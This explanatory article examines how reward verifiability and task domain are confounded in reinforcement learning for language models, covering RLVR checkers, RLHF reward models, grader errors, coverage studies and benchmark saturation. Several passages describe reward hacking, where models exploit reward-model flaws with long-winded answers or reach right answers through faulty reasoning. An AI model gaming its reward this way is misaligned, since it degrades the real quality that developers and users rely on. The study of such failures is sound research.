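# Separating reward verifiability from task domain in reinforcement learning for language models

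## Two kinds of reward and the problem of comparing them

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving each of its attempts a numerical score, called a reward, and adjusting the system to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. The reward comes from two main sources. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's output using a reference answer, software tests or a proof checker. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward usually comes from a reward model, a second neural network trained on preference judgments to predict which responses people prefer. The reward model scores a whole response without using a reference answer.

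RLHF is the older of the two. OpenAI used it for InstructGPT in 2022 and then for ChatGPT. The name RLVR dates from the Tülu 3 project of late 2024, as Lambert (2025), who worked on it, recounts in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Checkers are easy to write for mathematics and code but hard to write for conversation, advice or fiction, so training tends to use checkers for the first group and reward models for the second. Comparisons of the two methods tend to keep this split. One model trains on mathematics with an answer checker, another trains on chat or stories with a reward model, and the difference in results is attributed to checkability. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) made such a comparison in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*. Their four chat-trained models averaged between 42.4 and 54.1 points on three chat benchmarks and one creative writing test,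 while four models that other groups had trained on mathematics averaged between 8.2 and 37.4. Bhaskar and colleagues concluded that the long reasoning a model learns through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not carry over well to open-ended tasks.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a similar weakness but explains it by subject matter rather than method. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned only from rule-based checks, did poorly at writing and open-domain questions, and the paper attributes this to the training's narrow focus on reasoning tasks. Neither result can show which explanation is right, because neither separates the effect of the subject from that of the reward. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Where and What to Reward?* that RLVR and RLHF differ both in the prompts and in what earns the reward, so comparing an RLVR model with an RLHF model cannot show which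 of the two made the difference.

### How the training works

A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model a policy and write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces response $y$ to prompt $x$.

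In each training step, the software draws a batch of prompts, and the current model writes one or more responses to each. A grader scores the responses. The training algorithm then changes the model's parameters slightly, making the tokens in better responses more probable and those in worse responses less probable. The updated model writes the next batch of responses. The main difference from supervised fine-tuning, the stage that usually comes before, is that nobody has to write example responses for the model to imitate. However, the method can only strengthen behavior that the model already produces occasionally.

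In classical reinforcement learning, say for a robot or a video game, each action changes the situation and rewards may arrive along the way. Lambert explains that the standard set-up for language models is simpler because one prompt and one response make up an episode, and a single reward covers every token in it. Systems that use tools or hold long conversations have longer episodes.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question. Over that time the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

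### The two rewards

The simplest verifiable reward, in the notation of Yin and colleagues, is

$$r_{\text{ver}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mathrm{ans}(y)\equiv a(x)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $a(x)$ is the reference answer to the prompt, and $\mathrm{ans}(y)$ is the final answer that a program extracts from the response, for instance from inside a box that the prompt asked for. The sign $\equiv$ stands for equivalence, so that 0.5 can match 1/2. Training with RLVR means maximising the average of this quantity over prompts and responses. The reasoning that leads up to the box earns nothing by itself, and a wrong argument with a right answer gets the full point. For programming tasks, DeepSeek compiled the model's code and ran it against test cases instead. (Verifiability comes in degrees, since some checkers are themselves language models.)

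An RLHF reward takes more work, because someone has to build the grader first. People, or increasingly other language models, look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model $r_\phi$ then learns to give each response a number such that differences between numbers predict the choices:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_\phi(x,y_1)-r_\phi(x,y_2))}}.$$

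This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for paired comparisons. If two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that one is preferred to the other is 50%. A lead of one point raises the chance for the higher-scoring response to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so a reward of 3 has no absolute meaning, unlike "correct". DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 such pairs, which an earlier DeepSeek model had judged.

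With the reward model in place, the RLHF objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model before reinforcement learning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new model's probability for a response and the old model's, taken over responses that the new model writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and increases as those probabilities diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

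The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an estimate. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain the danger in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book. A reward model may predict human choices well on the responses it learned from, but training pushes the language model towards whatever scores highest, which may include kinds of text that were rare or absent in the preference data. Reward model errors that had little effect on average can then determine what the language model learns. This is usually called reward hacking, where the training score goes up without any improvement in the quality it is meant to measure. Long-winded or repetitive answers are typical results.

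Either kind of reward can be used with or without the penalty. DeepSeek kept a small one ($\beta=0.001$) while training against rule-based checks, and Yin and colleagues set it to zero for every run, with both kinds of reward. A study that applies the penalty in its RLHF run but not in its RLVR run has therefore changed something besides the reward.

### Comparing responses within a group

A score is of little use to the training algorithm until it has something to compare it with. One point for a correct answer means one thing on a question that the model always gets right and another on a question that it almost never solves. Older methods such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) train an additional network to estimate what score to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops that network. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the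 same prompt and measures each against the others:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The result, $A_i$, is called the advantage and applies to every token in response $i$. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. A limit on the size of each update keeps a single batch from changing the model too much.

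Suppose that a model writes four responses to one mathematics question, and that two different graders score them. The figures below are invented.

| Response | Checker's reward | Advantage | Reward model's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, clear explanation | 1 | +1.00 | 3 | +1.18 |
| Wrong answer, persuasive explanation | 0 | −1.00 | 1 | +0.39 |
| Right answer, hardly any explanation | 1 | +1.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
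| Wrong answer, garbled text | 0 | −1.00 | −4 | −1.57 |

Both halves of the table use the same prompt, responses and algorithm, but the persuasive wrong answer becomes less likely under the checker and more likely under the reward model. The terse right answer becomes more likely only under the checker. The scale of the scores doesn't cause these differences, since doubling all the scores in a group or adding ten to each would not change the advantages.

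The two kinds of reward also differ in how often they give the model something to learn from. With a verifiable reward, if just one of 16 responses is correct, its advantage is about +3.9 and each of the others gets about −0.26, so a rare success has a large effect on the update. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are right, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. A reward model seldom gives 16 different texts exactly the same score, so it nearly always provides a direction for the update, whether good or bad. Liu and colleagues therefore see the statistical problem of RLVR as finding rare successes, and that of RLHF as estimating a hidden quantity from noisy judgments.

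GRPO can use rewards from any source, and Lambert notes that the whole group of related algorithms works with either kind of reward. But GRPO is now so closely linked with RLVR that it is easy to confuse the two. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for example, defines GRPO with rewards of 0 and 1. *DeepSeekMath*, which first used GRPO, shows that developers can train a model on mathematics without using a checker during training. Its rewards came from a learned scoring network, whose training labels were based on whether answers were correct rather than on people's preferences.

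### Separating two causes

The domain of a task is the subject matter of its prompts, such as mathematics, code, medicine or fiction. A task family is a narrower group of tasks that share subject, format and difficulty. Competition problems with a single numerical answer and problems that require a full proof are both in the domain of mathematics, but they belong to different task families. To measure the effect of a reward, a researcher would ideally change the reward and keep the task family fixed.

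The logic is the same as in a field trial. A farmer puts fertiliser A on a clay field and fertiliser B on a sandy one. The clay field yields 50 sacks of grain and the sandy field 30. The farmer may be tempted to order more of fertiliser A, but soil and fertiliser changed together, and the harvest cannot tell their effects apart. This is confounding. At least three different states of affairs would have produced the same two harvests:

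| Field | Only soil matters | Only fertiliser matters | Only A on clay does well |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on clay (harvested) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| B on sand (harvested) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| A on sand (never tried) | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| B on clay (never tried) | 50 | 30 | 30 |

The farmer needs to try the missing combinations, because more fields of the first two sorts would not help. An experiment that combines each level of one factor with each level of another has a crossed design, and each combination is called a cell. Here, two fertilisers and two soils make four cells. In the last column, switching from B to A adds 20 sacks on clay and nothing on sand. When the effect of one factor depends on the level of another, the two factors interact, so how much the fertiliser adds can only be stated for a particular soil.

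In reinforcement learning for language models, the effect of a reward can depend on the task domain. Yin and colleagues replaced a checker with a reward model on two sets of prompts and measured the result on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the quality of replies to open-ended requests. The replacement added 4.4 points when the training prompts were competition mathematics and 12.7 points when they were web questions from many fields. The domain may not explain the whole gap, because the checker was a fixed rule for the mathematics and a small language model for the web questions. Still, a single figure for the effect of the reward model would have misdescribed both cases.

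Commercial training recipes rarely vary reward type and task domain independently, since their purpose is to produce a good model. DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, went through two stages of reinforcement learning, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) observes that the stages differ in scope as well as in reward design. The first stage used only rule-based rewards and covered reasoning tasks. The second covered all kinds of requests and added reward models for helpfulness and safety. A change in the model's behaviour between the two stages could therefore come from the new prompts, the new rewards or both.

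Two disputes depend on telling these causes apart. The first is whether progress slows on tasks whose answers nobody can check. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes RLVR as suited to mathematics and coding tasks that are easy to verify, and not to tasks that are hard to verify. If subject matter accounts for much of the gap, however, better checkers alone would not close it. The second is whether bad behaviour in trained models comes from the type of reward or the type of task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that RLVR leaves no flawed reward model to exploit, only gaps in the check itself. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. But it also introduced the general, non-reasoning prompts in those same 400 steps.

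## What makes a reward verifiable

Whether a response can be checked depends on more than its subject, although people usually treat mathematics and code as verifiable and writing as not. It also depends on the exact task, the grader (the program, person or model that does the checking) and the time and money available. For example, if a competition problem has a whole-number answer and the answer key is available, a short program can grade thousands of attempts in a second. Without the key, somebody has to solve the problem before grading the first attempt, even though the subject and wording are the same.

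In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes a "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. Some tasks, such as a sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. To test the law, a researcher first has to define "verifiable".

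### Four meanings of the word

"Verifiable" can refer to at least four things: whether a right answer exists, how often the grader is wrong, how much of the desired quality the check measures, and how many resources each check takes. A task can rate well on one of these and badly on another.

*Existence.* *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) calls a task "fully verifiable" when the input $X$ completely determines the output $Y$ (in its notation, $H(Y\mid X)=0$). The paper adds that computing this output may still be intractable. For example, whether White can force a win from the opening position in chess has a definite answer, but there are far too many possible games to search. On other tasks, people persistently disagree about the right answer, and the paper proves that no checker with fixed yes-or-no verdicts can be right every time on these tasks.

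*Grader error.* *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tests four programs that check mathematics answers. Xin took 4,990 correct answers, rewrote them in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, and recorded whether each program still accepted them. On the forms each program is meant to handle, acceptance ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Two settings of the same software library disagreed on half of the cases, and most of that library's failures came from spaces and punctuation. Another program accepted wrong answers. It tolerates a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted 10,001 when the right answer was 10,000, and it also accepted off-by-one errors whenever the right answer was larger. Xin ran no training, and real models don't produce all these variants equally often, so the figures cannot show how much grader errors would harm a model. But because the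 mathematics was the same throughout, the differences must come from the graders.

Different kinds of graders make different mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compares a rule-based checker with a language-model judge on the same 500 mathematics problems. The checker wrongly rejected 52 answers (false negatives) and wrongly accepted none (false positives). It rejected 0.028672, for example, because the answer key gave the same number as 448/15625. The judge wrongly rejected 81 answers and wrongly accepted 168. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes choosing among five grading programs before training. It reports that two of them made more mistakes of both kinds, and that the chosen program could still fail on unusual formats.

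Software tests are sometimes wrong too. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding problems from real projects, in which a model has to repair a program and hidden tests grade the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but the problem never mentions that name, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, which is at least 16% of the full set. Epoch AI, a research institute, had earlier estimated 5–10%, so estimates of grader error seem to depend partly on how closely people check.

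A grader can make no mistakes and still have low coverage, meaning that it does not check most of what people want. For instance, fixing how an answer checker handles full stops would not make it check the argument that leads to the answer. To widen coverage, a developer has to add another check or use another grader.

*Cost.* Wei notes that preparation can reduce the work of checking, as an answer key does for a competition problem and a good set of test cases does for a programming task. But somebody has to pay for the preparation and for making sure that it is sound. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, another set of coding tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspect, and five engineers reviewed each flagged task. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Training adds running costs, because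 the grader has to score every attempt. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, says in a passage quoted by Willison (2025) that a model can practise a task only if it can start afresh, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each. These conditions are features of the set-up rather than of the subject.

Wei's own list has five properties, and they line up only partly with the four meanings.

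| Wei's property | What it requires | Meaning it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees on what a good solution is | Existence |
| Fast to verify | A check takes seconds | Cost |
| Scalable to verify | Many checks can run at once | Cost |
| Low noise | The result follows the solution's quality closely | Grader error and coverage together |
| Continuous reward | The check can rank solutions | None of the four |

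"Low noise" covers two problems with different remedies. A programmer can quickly fix a checker that rejects right answers because of a full stop, but debugging won't help if the checker ignores the reasoning. "Continuous reward" describes the form of the score, and judged on that property alone, a reward model does better than an answer checker. Wei concedes that most benchmarks lack this property and suggests averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples.

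### Hard cases

Even within one subject, some answers are easier to check than others, depending on how they are written. For example, the sum of two even numbers is even because the numbers can be written as $2m$ and $2n$, and their sum is $2(m+n)$. If this proof is written in prose, a reader has to judge whether each step follows. A mathematician can also write it in Lean, a programming language for proofs, whose checker accepts a proof only if every step obeys the rules of logic. The checker almost never errs, and it checks this proof in a moment.

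However, the translation takes work and creates a new risk that the formal statement differs from the one the mathematician had in mind. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this can write a statement that is true and provable but isn't the one they intended. Faults in Lean problems may be common. Xin cites an audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) in which automatic checks of five Lean benchmarks produced 4,833 findings. Lean's checker also doesn't measure whether a proof is clear or elegant, which a human reader of the prose version might notice.

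A correct answer can come from wrong steps. Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the method is invalid. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found six kinds of faulty reasoning behind the correct answers of a small model trained on a final-answer reward. In what they call a miracle step, the right result appears without any derivation. They then gave stronger models 32 questions on which all of the small model's correct answers had rested on faulty reasoning. Faulty reasoning lay behind 12 in 25 correct answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and 4 in 29 from GPT-5. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because they come from 2025 models and questions chosen to trip a model up.

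Whether full marks for 1/4 count as a grader error depends on what the grader is for. If the aim is a correct answer, the grader did its job. If the aim is sound mathematics, it failed. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) takes the stricter view and defines the correctness of a solution $S$ to a problem $P$ as

$$\mathrm{Correctness}(S\mid P)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}V(s_i\mid P,H_{i-1}).$$

$V$ is 1 if step $s_i$ contains no error, given the problem and the earlier steps $H_{i-1}$, and 0 if it does, so a single bad step makes the whole product zero. This reward checks much more than the final answer, but steps written in prose need a judge. Mang and colleagues used a language model with a rubric (a written list of criteria) for each problem. Such a grader is slower and makes errors of its own.

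Code can pass its tests and still be hard to read. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) takes nine characteristics of software quality from an international standard and uses tests to measure only one of them, correctness. Other programs can measure some of the rest, such as running time, but readability is harder to measure. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) warns that correct but cryptic code can still burden the people who work with it. Test results are not even a rough guide to simplicity. In *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026), code that passed its tests was longer on average than code that failed, and the models that passed more often tended to write more complex code.

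The research organisation METR (2026) had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 patches (proposed changes to the code) that AI models from 2024 and 2025 had written for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the automated tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests did not cover. Others failed to fix the problem or broke something else, so passing the tests did not guarantee even correctness. The maintainers' judgements were also imperfect. They accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and the estimate of one half allows for this.

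Fiction has verifiable parts as well. If a story must have no more than 500 words, a program can count them correctly every time with very little computation. This satisfies three of the four meanings of "verifiable" as fully as any mathematics problem does. But coverage is so poor that a model could earn full marks with a single word.

### Measuring how much programs and rubrics capture

Coverage is difficult to measure because nobody has a complete list of the qualities that people want. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies it using choices that people had already made in ordinary life, such as when a maintainer merges a patch, a conference accepts a paper or readers vote for a story. The data set holds 2.8 million texts and 317 million of these judgments from seven domains: mathematics, software, law, academic research,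 journalism, fiction and humour. The researchers turned this data into 42 tasks. In each task, a predictor has to tell from the text which items people preferred.

They compared three predictors:

- **Programs only (V).** The predictor sees the scores of programs, which may run tests on a patch or simply count words.
- **Programs plus rubrics (VA).** It also sees the scores that a language model gives for written criteria, such as whether a patch comes with a clear account of what changed and why.
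- **Full model (VAT).** A language model trains on the texts and the recorded choices, usually with the other scores as well, and can pick up patterns that nobody has put into words.

Each predictor gets an AUC score, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen other one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The gaps are differences between these scores:

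$$\text{verifiability gap}=\mathrm{AUC}_{VA}-\mathrm{AUC}_{V},\qquad \text{articulability gap}=\mathrm{AUC}_{VAT}-\mathrm{AUC}_{VA}.$$

Some choices are harder to predict than others, so Spangher and colleagues also express the gaps as shares of $\mathrm{AUC}_{VAT}-0.5$, the full model's lead over guessing, which they call the shared preference. For merged patches, the full model scored .692, a lead of .192. Programs alone scored .550, a lead of .050, or 26% of the full model's lead. The table gives the same calculation for three more tasks, with shares rounded.

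| Task | V | VA | VAT | Share from programs | Share that rubrics add | Share only the full model captures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch merged on GitHub | .550 | .638 | .692 | 26% | 46% | 28% |
| Votes for mathematics answers | .575 | .640 | .688 | 40% | 35% | 26% |
| Votes for short stories | .609 | .665 | .792 | 37% | 19% | 43% |
| Citations of research papers | .695 | .724 | .888 | 50% | 7% | 42% |

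The articulability gap, in the last column, ranged from 8% to 26% of the shared preference in mathematics and from 8% to 28% in software, though one competitive-programming task had almost none. In fiction and peer review it was 34–39%. So even in the two subjects usually called verifiable, programs and rubrics together miss a good part of what readers and maintainers prefer, and programs alone miss more.

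A longer list of criteria probably would not close the gap for the short stories. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from .607 to .665, and the researchers estimated that it would level off at .668. The citation gap is less settled, since a longer search might still narrow it. The .692 for merged patches is also provisional because that full model was not trained with the standard recipe, and the 28% at the top of the software range depends on that score.

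In the column for programs, citations look more verifiable than merged patches because most of the programs verify nothing. Of the 940 program scores in the study, 918 were surface statistics such as length, and only 17 came from a real check, all of them in the task about merged patches. Spangher and colleagues therefore built real checks for other tasks where they could, with modest results. A check of the final answer in competition mathematics scored .649 by itself but added nothing to the surface statistics. For contributions to mathlib, a shared library of Lean proofs, a set of checks on the Lean code predicted acceptance barely better than chance, at .539.

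These results measure how well a predictor recovers recorded preferences. Spangher and colleagues ran no reinforcement learning, and a score that predicts well, as length might for stories, can still lead to reward hacking once a model trains on it. A poor predictor can also be a useful reward. Published news articles have already been edited, as the researchers point out, so a fact-checking program would find hardly any differences among them and would not predict their popularity, but a model that makes up facts could still learn a great deal from it.

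### A matter of degree

Fiction is still harder to check than mathematics or programming because it has nothing like their large stocks of answer keys and test suites. In the preference study, programs and rubrics together captured, on average, at least 85% of the shared preference in mathematics and software, compared with 61–85% in humour, fiction and peer review. But law and journalism also reached 85%, and few people would call those subjects verifiable. These averages are a reason to place tasks on a scale of verifiability, where subjects overlap, rather than sort subjects into two classes.

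Some writers instead define verifiability by the type of grader. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, separates training against a learned judge from training against a program, such as a unit test, an exact-match check or an F1 score. This is an improvement because it describes the reward and does not restrict the subject. But these programs can score the same answer very differently. In question answering, an F1 score measures the word overlap between a response and the reference answer. If the reference is "not guilty" and the model answers "guilty", the F1 score is 0.67 out of 1, while an exact-match check gives zero. Training with either reward would count as RLVR, so anyone comparing runs by that label alone would treat the two rewards as the same.

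## The inference from math-versus-writing comparisons

Many claims about verifiability rest on two sets of results that differ in subject as well as in reward. The simplest version of the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training on mathematics with a checker produced gain A.
2. Training on writing with a judge (a person or language model that grades responses) produced a smaller gain, B.
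3. The mathematics run had a verifiable reward and the writing run did not.
4. Therefore, verifiability explains the gap between A and B.

The conclusion follows from the premises only if the two runs differ in no other relevant way. People seldom state this assumption, and it is hard to defend. Pretraining may have prepared the model better for one subject than for the other, and a story is usually much longer than the final answer to a mathematics problem.

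The amount of training can also differ between math and writing. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner says reasoning models are good at math and coding because developers trained them on so much of both. She considers automatic grading the main reason developers chose these subjects but lists others: step-by-step thinking often helps in them, success in them looks impressive, coding sells well, and AI companies already employ many programmers. Developers might therefore have trained more on code than on poetry even without automatic grading.

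Whether the extra training counts as an effect of verifiability depends on the question. Someone forecasting AI progress may want to include it, because cheap grading helps make long training runs possible. But testing whether a model learns more per attempt from a checker than from a judge requires giving both runs the same number of attempts.

Wei predicts, based on the verifier's law, that AI will probably be much smarter at verifiable tasks than at others. Even the weaker claim that verifiability explains most of the gap between math and writing requires a way to tell how much of that gap comes from the reward and how much from other factors.

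### Dividing the gap

Let $Y(d,r)$ be the average gain from training in domain $d$ with reward $r$. The comparison supplies two of these quantities, one for mathematics with a checker and one for writing with a judge. To separate the causes, a researcher needs a third, for mathematics with a judge:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\underbrace{Y(\text{math, checker})-Y(\text{writing, judge})}_{\text{observed gap}}
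={}&\underbrace{Y(\text{math, checker})-Y(\text{math, judge})}_{\text{effect of the reward within math}}\\
&+\underbrace{Y(\text{math, judge})-Y(\text{writing, judge})}_{\text{effect of the domain under a judge}}
\end{aligned}
$$

The third quantity appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels, and its value cannot be inferred from the observed gap. The table shows three possibilities, with invented gains.

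| Math, checker | Math, judge | Writing, judge | Observed gap | Effect of the reward | Effect of the domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 12 | 14 | 4 | 8 | −2 | 10 |

If training with the judge produces a gain of 10 in mathematics, switching to a checker adds only 2 points, a quarter of the 8-point gap. If the judge produces a gain of 4, the switch accounts for the whole gap. A study that ran only the first and third cells would find the same gap in both cases, and even if the judge did better than the checker in mathematics, as in the last row. "Domain" covers everything that changes with the subject, including pretraining and length, so even a complete row would not show why mathematics is easier to improve.

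A researcher could instead split the gap using the fourth cell, writing with a checker. Suppose this checker only counts words and produces a gain of 3 in writing. With the values in the first row, the gain from a checker is then 2 points larger than the gain from a judge in mathematics, but 1 point smaller in writing. The domain effect is 6 points with a judge and 9 with a checker. Both routes add up to 8 points, but the share of the gap attributed to verifiability depends on the route because reward and domain interact.

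The fourth cell is rare in practice but possible to fill. Toner points out that a program can easily check whether a poem meets set constraints, and suggests that developers neglect such tasks because few people need them. However, such checks have low coverage, so a good result would be weak evidence about poetry as a whole.

### Two yardsticks

Unlike the invented gains, real gains in mathematics and writing are often measured in different units. Researchers usually measure mathematics by the percentage of problems a model answers correctly, and writing by a judge's preferences or marks. Subtracting a rise of 4 points in a judge's marks from a rise of 12 percentage points in correct answers gives a number without a clear meaning.

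This affects only part of the equation. The effect of the reward within mathematics compares two accuracies, so it makes sense, but the effect of the domain subtracts writing marks from an accuracy. If the writing judge in the first row of the table had used a scale twice as long, the same improvement in the stories would count as 8 points instead of 4, and the gap would shrink from 8 to 4. The reward would then explain half of the gap instead of a quarter, although neither the models nor their training had changed.

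Dividing each gain by the spread of scores on its own test would remove the dependence on the length of the scale. It would not make the gains equivalent, because a test on which all models score alike would then turn a small improvement into a large number. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that the problem exists even without a second subject. A degree Celsius is the same amount of heat difference anywhere on the thermometer, but a small step in a benchmark score can be a giant leap in capability, or the reverse. (The "y" in the title is the vertical axis of a chart.)

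Pass-or-fail scores can also mislead by hiding gradual progress. In *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, 12 models from a span of three years attempted one task, reproducing a piece of research. Success seemed to appear suddenly, but a finer measure showed a steady trend that had been visible years earlier. The earliest models came nowhere near a correct result, so anyone trying to write a check at the time would have found nothing in their work to reward and might have concluded that the task couldn't be verified. This is a single task, but it suggests that cause and effect can run the other way, with people calling a task hard to verify partly because models are still bad at it.

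Some comparisons score both kinds of model on the same benchmarks. Bhaskar and colleagues, for example, tested their chat-trained and mathematics-trained models on chat and writing benchmarks, so the scores can be compared directly. Sharing benchmarks does not, however, separate the effect of the prompts from that of the rewards.

### Benchmark ceilings

Scores on existing benchmarks seem to offer a simpler comparison, because no one has to run any training. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* compares the best scores that models have reached on tests of code, mathematics, question answering and writing. The paper is mainly theoretical. It defines a task's reliability ceiling as

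$$R^*=\frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)},$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the desired output $Y$ before anyone has seen the prompt $X$, and $I(X;Y)$ is the amount of that uncertainty that the prompt removes. If the prompt settles the output completely, $R^*$ is 1. If some uncertainty remains, the paper divides it into a part that more information could remove, such as a missing detail in a software specification, and a subjective part that no information could remove because readers want different things. The paper places creative writing among the tasks with a subjective part.

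As an illustration, the paper takes data on code, mathematics and question-answering benchmarks from earlier work by Akhtar and colleagues and adds seven writing benchmarks. For each one it records the top score and a saturation index, which is high when the best five models are too close together to tell apart:

$$S=e^{-R^2},\qquad R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\sqrt{\big(s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)\big)/\sqrt{n}}}.$$

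Here $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the best and fifth-best scores as fractions of the maximum, and $n$ is the number of test items. All but one of the writing benchmarks were highly saturated, and most of them had top scores well below the maximum. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had nearly perfect top scores. Results for question answering were mixed. On some of the more ambiguous tests, such as Natural Questions, models also had similar scores well below the maximum.

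The paper takes the low writing scores to suggest that part of what readers want is missing from the prompt and cannot be supplied. It doesn't attribute them to reinforcement learning or to the lack of a checker during training. If this explanation is right, the low ceiling is an effect of the domain, because changing the reward would not settle what readers disagree about. Citing these scores as evidence that checkers make training work better adds a claim that the paper does not make.

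The index is also limited evidence for the ceiling, because it compares models at one point in time and cannot show that scores have stopped rising. Its value depends heavily on the number of test items. With top scores of 80% and 75%, the index is 0.93 for a 100-item test, which the paper classes as very high saturation, but 0.49 for a 10,000-item test, which it classes as moderate. A short writing test can therefore look more saturated than a long mathematics test with the same scores.

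The formula also suits mathematics better than writing. The term $s(1-s)$ is the variance of a score that can only be 0 (wrong) or 1 (right). If a judge gives half the stories 7 out of 10 and the other half 8, the average is 0.75 and the formula gives a variance of 0.1875, but the actual variance is 0.0025. Overstating the variance makes the models look harder to tell apart and so raises the index. Also, a model can match every entry in an answer key, but a strict judge may never give full marks to any story, even the best ones by people.

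### Trends over time

One can also compare how quickly hard-to-check and easy-to-check abilities improve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls a stall in AI progress unlikely, on the grounds that every capability the company can measure has followed the same curve, including ones that "feel 'squishier,'" such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. The passage doesn't mention reinforcement learning or verifiability. A reader who took it as evidence that checkers matter little would have to assume that these abilities are hard to verify and that Anthropic trained them without checkers.

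The first assumption is doubtful for some of the work, because an open-ended task can still have a result that is easy to check. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one of these tasks, Claude had to find out why an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. The request was vague, but Claude could reproduce the crash and confirm that the fix stopped it.

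The measurements are less reliable than the phrase "the same curve" suggests. Another Claude model judged whether each session had succeeded, and Anthropic notes that changes in the workload can change the success rate in the short term. For code quality, the article relies on staff opinions. Many staff thought that Claude's code had been worse than human code in late 2025 and was about equal by the time of writing. These results are encouraging, but they cover only software engineering at one company and don't compare software with fiction, or rewards from a checker with rewards from a judge.

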